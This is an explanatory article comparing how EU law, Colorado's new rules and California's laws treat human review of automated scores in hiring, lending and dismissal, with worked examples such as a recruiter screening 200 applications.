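Few laws require the kind of proof that Green wants from institutions. Some require only that a person take part in a decision. Others require the person to know about automation bias, or to be competent to judge the case and free to disagree with the machine's output. Under Colorado's new rules, employers who claim that a score did not influence a decision must produce evidence of the review.

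### When a score is already a decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it affects them legally or in a similarly significant way. There are exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention and contest the decision.

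The word "solely" in Article 22 of the GDPR gives organisations a reason to add a nominal reviewer. In 2019 the researcher Ben Wagner called this "quasi-automation", a term that SmarterArticles' *No Robo Bosses Act* (2026) uses again in discussing Californian law. Wagner warned that rules written for fully automated decisions do not apply once people rubber-stamp the output. European data protection authorities tried to close this gap with guidelines, revised in 2018, under which a company cannot avoid Article 22 by "fabricating human involvement". The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data.

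In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. A bank had refused a woman a loan after receiving her score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied the score and that the bank made the decision. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score almost always led banks to refuse a consumer loan. The Court of Justice was also concerned that if only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, nobody would have to explain the score, because the bank usually does not know how the agency calculated it.

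Under this ruling, the test is how much the score influences the outcome. A loan officer who reads every file but refuses everyone with a low score may be drawing strongly on the score, even though the officer is not rubber-stamping. The court did not define how strong the influence has to be.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 in a set of amendments known as the digital omnibus. The new wording would let a company rely on the contract exception even if a person could have made the decision. This would make it easier to automate a decision openly, and so reduce the incentive to hire someone merely to sign off on it.

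### Awareness of automation bias in the AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act names automation bias, the tendency to over-rely on a system's output. The article applies to high-risk systems, which include software that filters job applications. The provider, which develops the system, must supply it in a way that enables the people overseeing it "to remain aware" of this tendency, understand the system's limits, interpret its output, and disregard or reverse that output.

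In *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025), the legal scholars Johann Laux and Hannah Ruschemeier question whether requiring awareness of automation bias is enough. They argue that the Act does not deal adequately with design and context as causes of the bias, and that an awareness requirement is hard to enforce. A provider could put a warning in the manual, but a regulator would struggle to show whether a reviewer was still aware of the bias months later. In the experiments on training, students who had just learned about automation bias still followed many wrong directives, which supports this criticism.

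But the Act requires more than awareness. Article 14 also requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively, "including with appropriate human-machine interface tools". A regulator could use this to object to software that hides the evidence behind a score. Article 26 requires deployers, the organisations that use the systems, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The Act thus regulates design, but much less specifically than it describes the bias. It sets no minimum time per case, and a provider cannot control the quota an employer later gives its staff. Whether "support" includes enough time to check is open to interpretation.

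"Effectively" is also open to interpretation. Gaube and colleagues describe three increasingly demanding ways in which oversight can be effective: a person takes over when the system fails, a person detects its errors, or the person and the system together do better than either would alone. An employer whose recruiters can carry on when the software crashes meets only the first standard, and those recruiters might never notice an unfair rejection.

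The Act sets a more concrete rule for remote biometric identification, which includes facial recognition. Under Article 14, deployers generally may not act on a match unless at least two competent people have separately verified it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for police, border and immigration work if it would be disproportionate. Two people who compare the same blurry photographs can make the same mistake, so a second reviewer might not have prevented Robert Williams's arrest in Detroit.

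Since February 2025, Article 4 of the EU AI Act has required providers and deployers to do their best to ensure that staff who work with AI understand it well enough. The Commission's omnibus proposal would replace this with a duty on governments and the Commission to encourage such training. It would also postpone the high-risk duties for areas such as hiring from August 2026 to December 2027 at the latest. The wording of Article 14, on human oversight, would not change. The delay would probably matter more to reviewers than the loss of the Article 4 duty, because the high-risk duties cover the interface and the reviewer's authority as well as training.

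### European guidance on the conditions of review

The EDPS guidance of September 2025 is more specific than either law about what makes review effective, but it expressly offers no legal interpretation. It adopts four conditions from earlier research: reviewers need a way to intervene, access to the relevant information, the power to override the system, and intentions that suit the role.

- **Time:** organisations should give reviewers enough time for the judgement they have to make. The guidance contrasts this with social media moderators, who may have seconds to assess whether a flagged post is harmful.
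- **Authority:** reviewers must be able to override the system without fear of consequences from their employer.
- **Interface:** even the colours on a screen can lead a reviewer to accept an output hastily, so the design should encourage critical thought without overloading the reviewer.
- **Training:** reviewers should see examples of the system's failures and learn how to respond. They should also know which kind of mistake matters more, and have criteria for decisions that have no objectively right answer.

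The condition about intentions is the hardest to put into law. The EDPS cites a study by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre in which 1,400 professionals made hiring and lending decisions, some with advice from an AI. They were no more likely to follow recommendations from a system designed to be fair than from one that was not, and they tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness. Even with more time or a clearer screen, a recruiter may examine every application carefully and still approve an unfair rejection because it suits the employer.

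The EDPS also proposes that when reviewers rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the organisation should presume that the system is deciding alone and apply safeguards accordingly. Colorado has since written a similar presumption into law.

### Colorado's presumption of influence

Colorado's law on automated decisions takes effect on 1 January 2027 and covers areas such as employment, lending, housing and healthcare. It applies if a system's output "materially influences" a decision. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) explains that the output must be more than a trivial factor and must affect the outcome. An employer could easily claim that its recruiters looked at a score but ignored it, and an applicant would have no way to prove otherwise.

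The state attorney general adopted rules on 19 November 2026 that put the burden on the employer. Staney (2026), in *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof*, quotes the adopted text in a newsletter for recruiters. If a system ranks, scores, classifies or recommends a person, and the employer reviews the output before or during the decision, the rules presume that it had a material influence. To rebut this, an employer can offer evidence that the person who decided:

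- independently reviewed substantial information other than the output,
- had the time reasonably necessary to do so,
- had the authority to conduct their own review, and
- had expertise in the subject.

In the rules' hiring example, a manager studies work samples, interviews every candidate and sees their AI scores. Seeing the scores triggers the presumption, but the manager can probably rebut it with evidence of the review. A manager who hires the top name on a ranked list without looking at anything else cannot rebut it. If a manager recorded a judgement before seeing the score but could change the decision afterwards, the presumption would still apply, though the record would be useful evidence against it.

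An employer can also point to a decision that went against the system's output, but this is the weakest item on the list. An employer could have its recruiters reject a few recommendations at random and present the results as proof of independence, while a careful recruiter with an accurate system might seldom have reason to disagree.

Businesses objected to the presumption. The US Chamber of Commerce's *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026) asked Colorado to narrow it to the standard in the statute. A manager can see a score without being influenced by it, and a company whose managers decide independently now has to document their work. But only the company can keep those records.

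The presumption determines only whether the law covers the decision. An employer can rebut it without showing that the decision was fair or correct, and the rejected applicant then loses the explanation and the chance of a second review that the law would otherwise provide. According to Staney, only the attorney general can enforce the law, companies have 60 days to correct a violation, and a court has suspended enforcement until two weeks after the judge rules in a challenge by the AI company xAI. In early December 2026, the rules were adopted but not yet final.

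### A second review at the applicant's request

If the law covers a rejection, the applicant can ask for a person to review it. The employer must complete the review within 45 days, without help from AI. PYMNTS's *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026) reports that the adopted rules specify when companies can refuse a request.

Under the Colorado Department of Law's August draft, *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), the reviewer should, where feasible, be someone who neither made the original decision nor works under the person who did. Managers must not steer the reviewer or retaliate. The company must record when the review took place, what evidence was available, and why the reviewer upheld or changed the decision. The reasons must address the applicant's evidence and cannot simply repeat the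 system's general logic.

Two examples in the draft show that a meaningful review does not always require reading the whole file. In one, a property company refuses to renew a tenant's lease because its software predicts that the tenant will not pay rent. The software counted rental violations that an investigation had cleared the tenant of. Running the software again would give the same answer, so the reviewer has to consider the evidence it lacked. In the other, a shop's software refuses a customer a credit card. The reviewer confirms that the software worked properly and that the customer's credit score was below the card's threshold, and the review can end there.

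The credit card example is sensible if the threshold is legitimate and the credit score is correct. Cigna gave a medical reason for refusing to pay for van Terheyden's blood test, so the same kind of check would not have been enough in that case.

The draft also treats a full reversal as a sign of meaningful review. Reviewers can carelessly reverse a correct decision, so this test has the same weakness as counting overrides.

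### Competence and corroboration in California

From 1 January 2027, California's privacy regulations also apply to automated decisions, including hiring decisions by larger businesses. As Zweifel-Keegan describes them, they apply only if a system substantially replaces human decision-making, meaning that the business uses its output without human involvement. To count as involved, a person must know how to interpret and use the output, analyse it together with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. These requirements mainly concern competence and authority, although the person must also carry out the analysis.

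A company that passes the test is exempt from these regulations, whereas in Colorado the same company would first have to overcome the presumption. Even companies that fail the test do not always have to offer an opt-out or a human appeal. One exception covers tools that a company uses only to assess whether an applicant can do the job, provided the tools work for that purpose and do not unlawfully discriminate.

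A separate Californian law, the No Robo Bosses Act, covers discipline and dismissal. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027. According to SmarterArticles, employers may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or fire a worker. If they rely primarily on one, a human reviewer has to corroborate its output with other information, such as a manager's evaluation, personnel records, the employee's work, peer reviews or interviews with witnesses. An employer may not use an output that the reviewer cannot corroborate or finds misleading. Penalties go up to $500 per violation, and workers themselves cannot sue under the law.

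Corroboration is a stronger requirement than approval, because the reviewer has to find something that supports the output. But SmarterArticles objects that the reviewer may be checking the machine's work with the machine's own numbers. Its example is an Amazon warehouse in Baltimore, where a system measured how long each worker's scanner was idle and generated warnings and dismissals. Amazon said supervisors could override the system. The warehouse dismissed about 300 full-time workers for inefficiency in just over a year.

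Suppose a similar system recommends dismissing 100 workers, and 20 of the recommendations are wrong because the workers' scanners were faulty. A manager who checks each recommendation against the scanner log will find that all 100 match. If the manager instead talks to colleagues and looks at the work completed, that evidence might support 72 of the 80 sound recommendations and only two of the 20 wrong ones. The company would then wrongly dismiss two people instead of 20, but it would also keep eight workers whose records justified dismissal.

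A useful test of supporting evidence is whether it would have looked different if the machine had been wrong. Checking the scanner log can reveal that the system confused two workers or added up the minutes incorrectly, but not that the scanner itself was at fault. Most of the sources on California's list could pass or fail this test. A personnel file may consist of warnings that the same system generated, and a manager may have written an evaluation while looking at the productivity figures. Witness interviews are more likely to be independent, unless the witness knows only what the system reported.

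### One recruiter and 200 applications

A hypothetical recruiter at a large hospital group approves software's recommendations on 200 job applications a day. Each application comes with a score and a recommendation to interview or reject the applicant. In a seven-hour day without breaks, the recruiter has just over two minutes per application on average. The table compares how the laws would probably apply if the recruiter looked only at the scores and if they also read every application.

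| Law | Recruiter looks only at the score | Recruiter also reads each application |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | The decision is in effect solely automated | A person is involved, but the score may still count as a decision if it strongly determines the result |
| EU AI Act, high-risk duties | The hospital has a weak case that its oversight is effective | The case is stronger if the recruiter is competent and free to disagree |
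| California's privacy regulations | The regulations apply | They do not apply if the recruiter understands the score and can change the decision |
| Colorado's law | The presumption of influence stands | The hospital can try to rebut it with records of the review |
| California's No Robo Bosses Act | Does not cover hiring | Does not cover hiring |

How long a review needs to take depends on what the recruiter has to check as well as on the number of applications. A recruiter with 200 applications for nursing jobs might have an average of two minutes for each. If 120 applicants lack the required licence, the recruiter might confirm each of those rejections in 15 seconds, leaving almost five minutes for each of the other 80. If all 200 are qualified and the recruiter has to compare their experience, two minutes each is much harder to defend as the time reasonably necessary.

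Reading the application would also be only a partly independent check on the score. The recruiter could notice a licence in the application that the software had overlooked. But if the applicant had invented a previous job, the recruiter's judgement and the software's score would both be based on the same false statement, and only a reference or another outside source would expose it.

Good records would show that the recruiter opened the applications, had time to read them and was allowed to disagree, but not how well the recruiter judged them. Suppose the software is wrong about ten applicants a day. One recruiter might correct eight of those mistakes and another none, even though both read every application and kept the same notes. None of these laws requires a reviewer to catch a set share of errors. The hospital could check how well its recruiter catches them by adding known errors to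 the queue, or by having experienced nurses judge a sample of the applications without seeing the scores.
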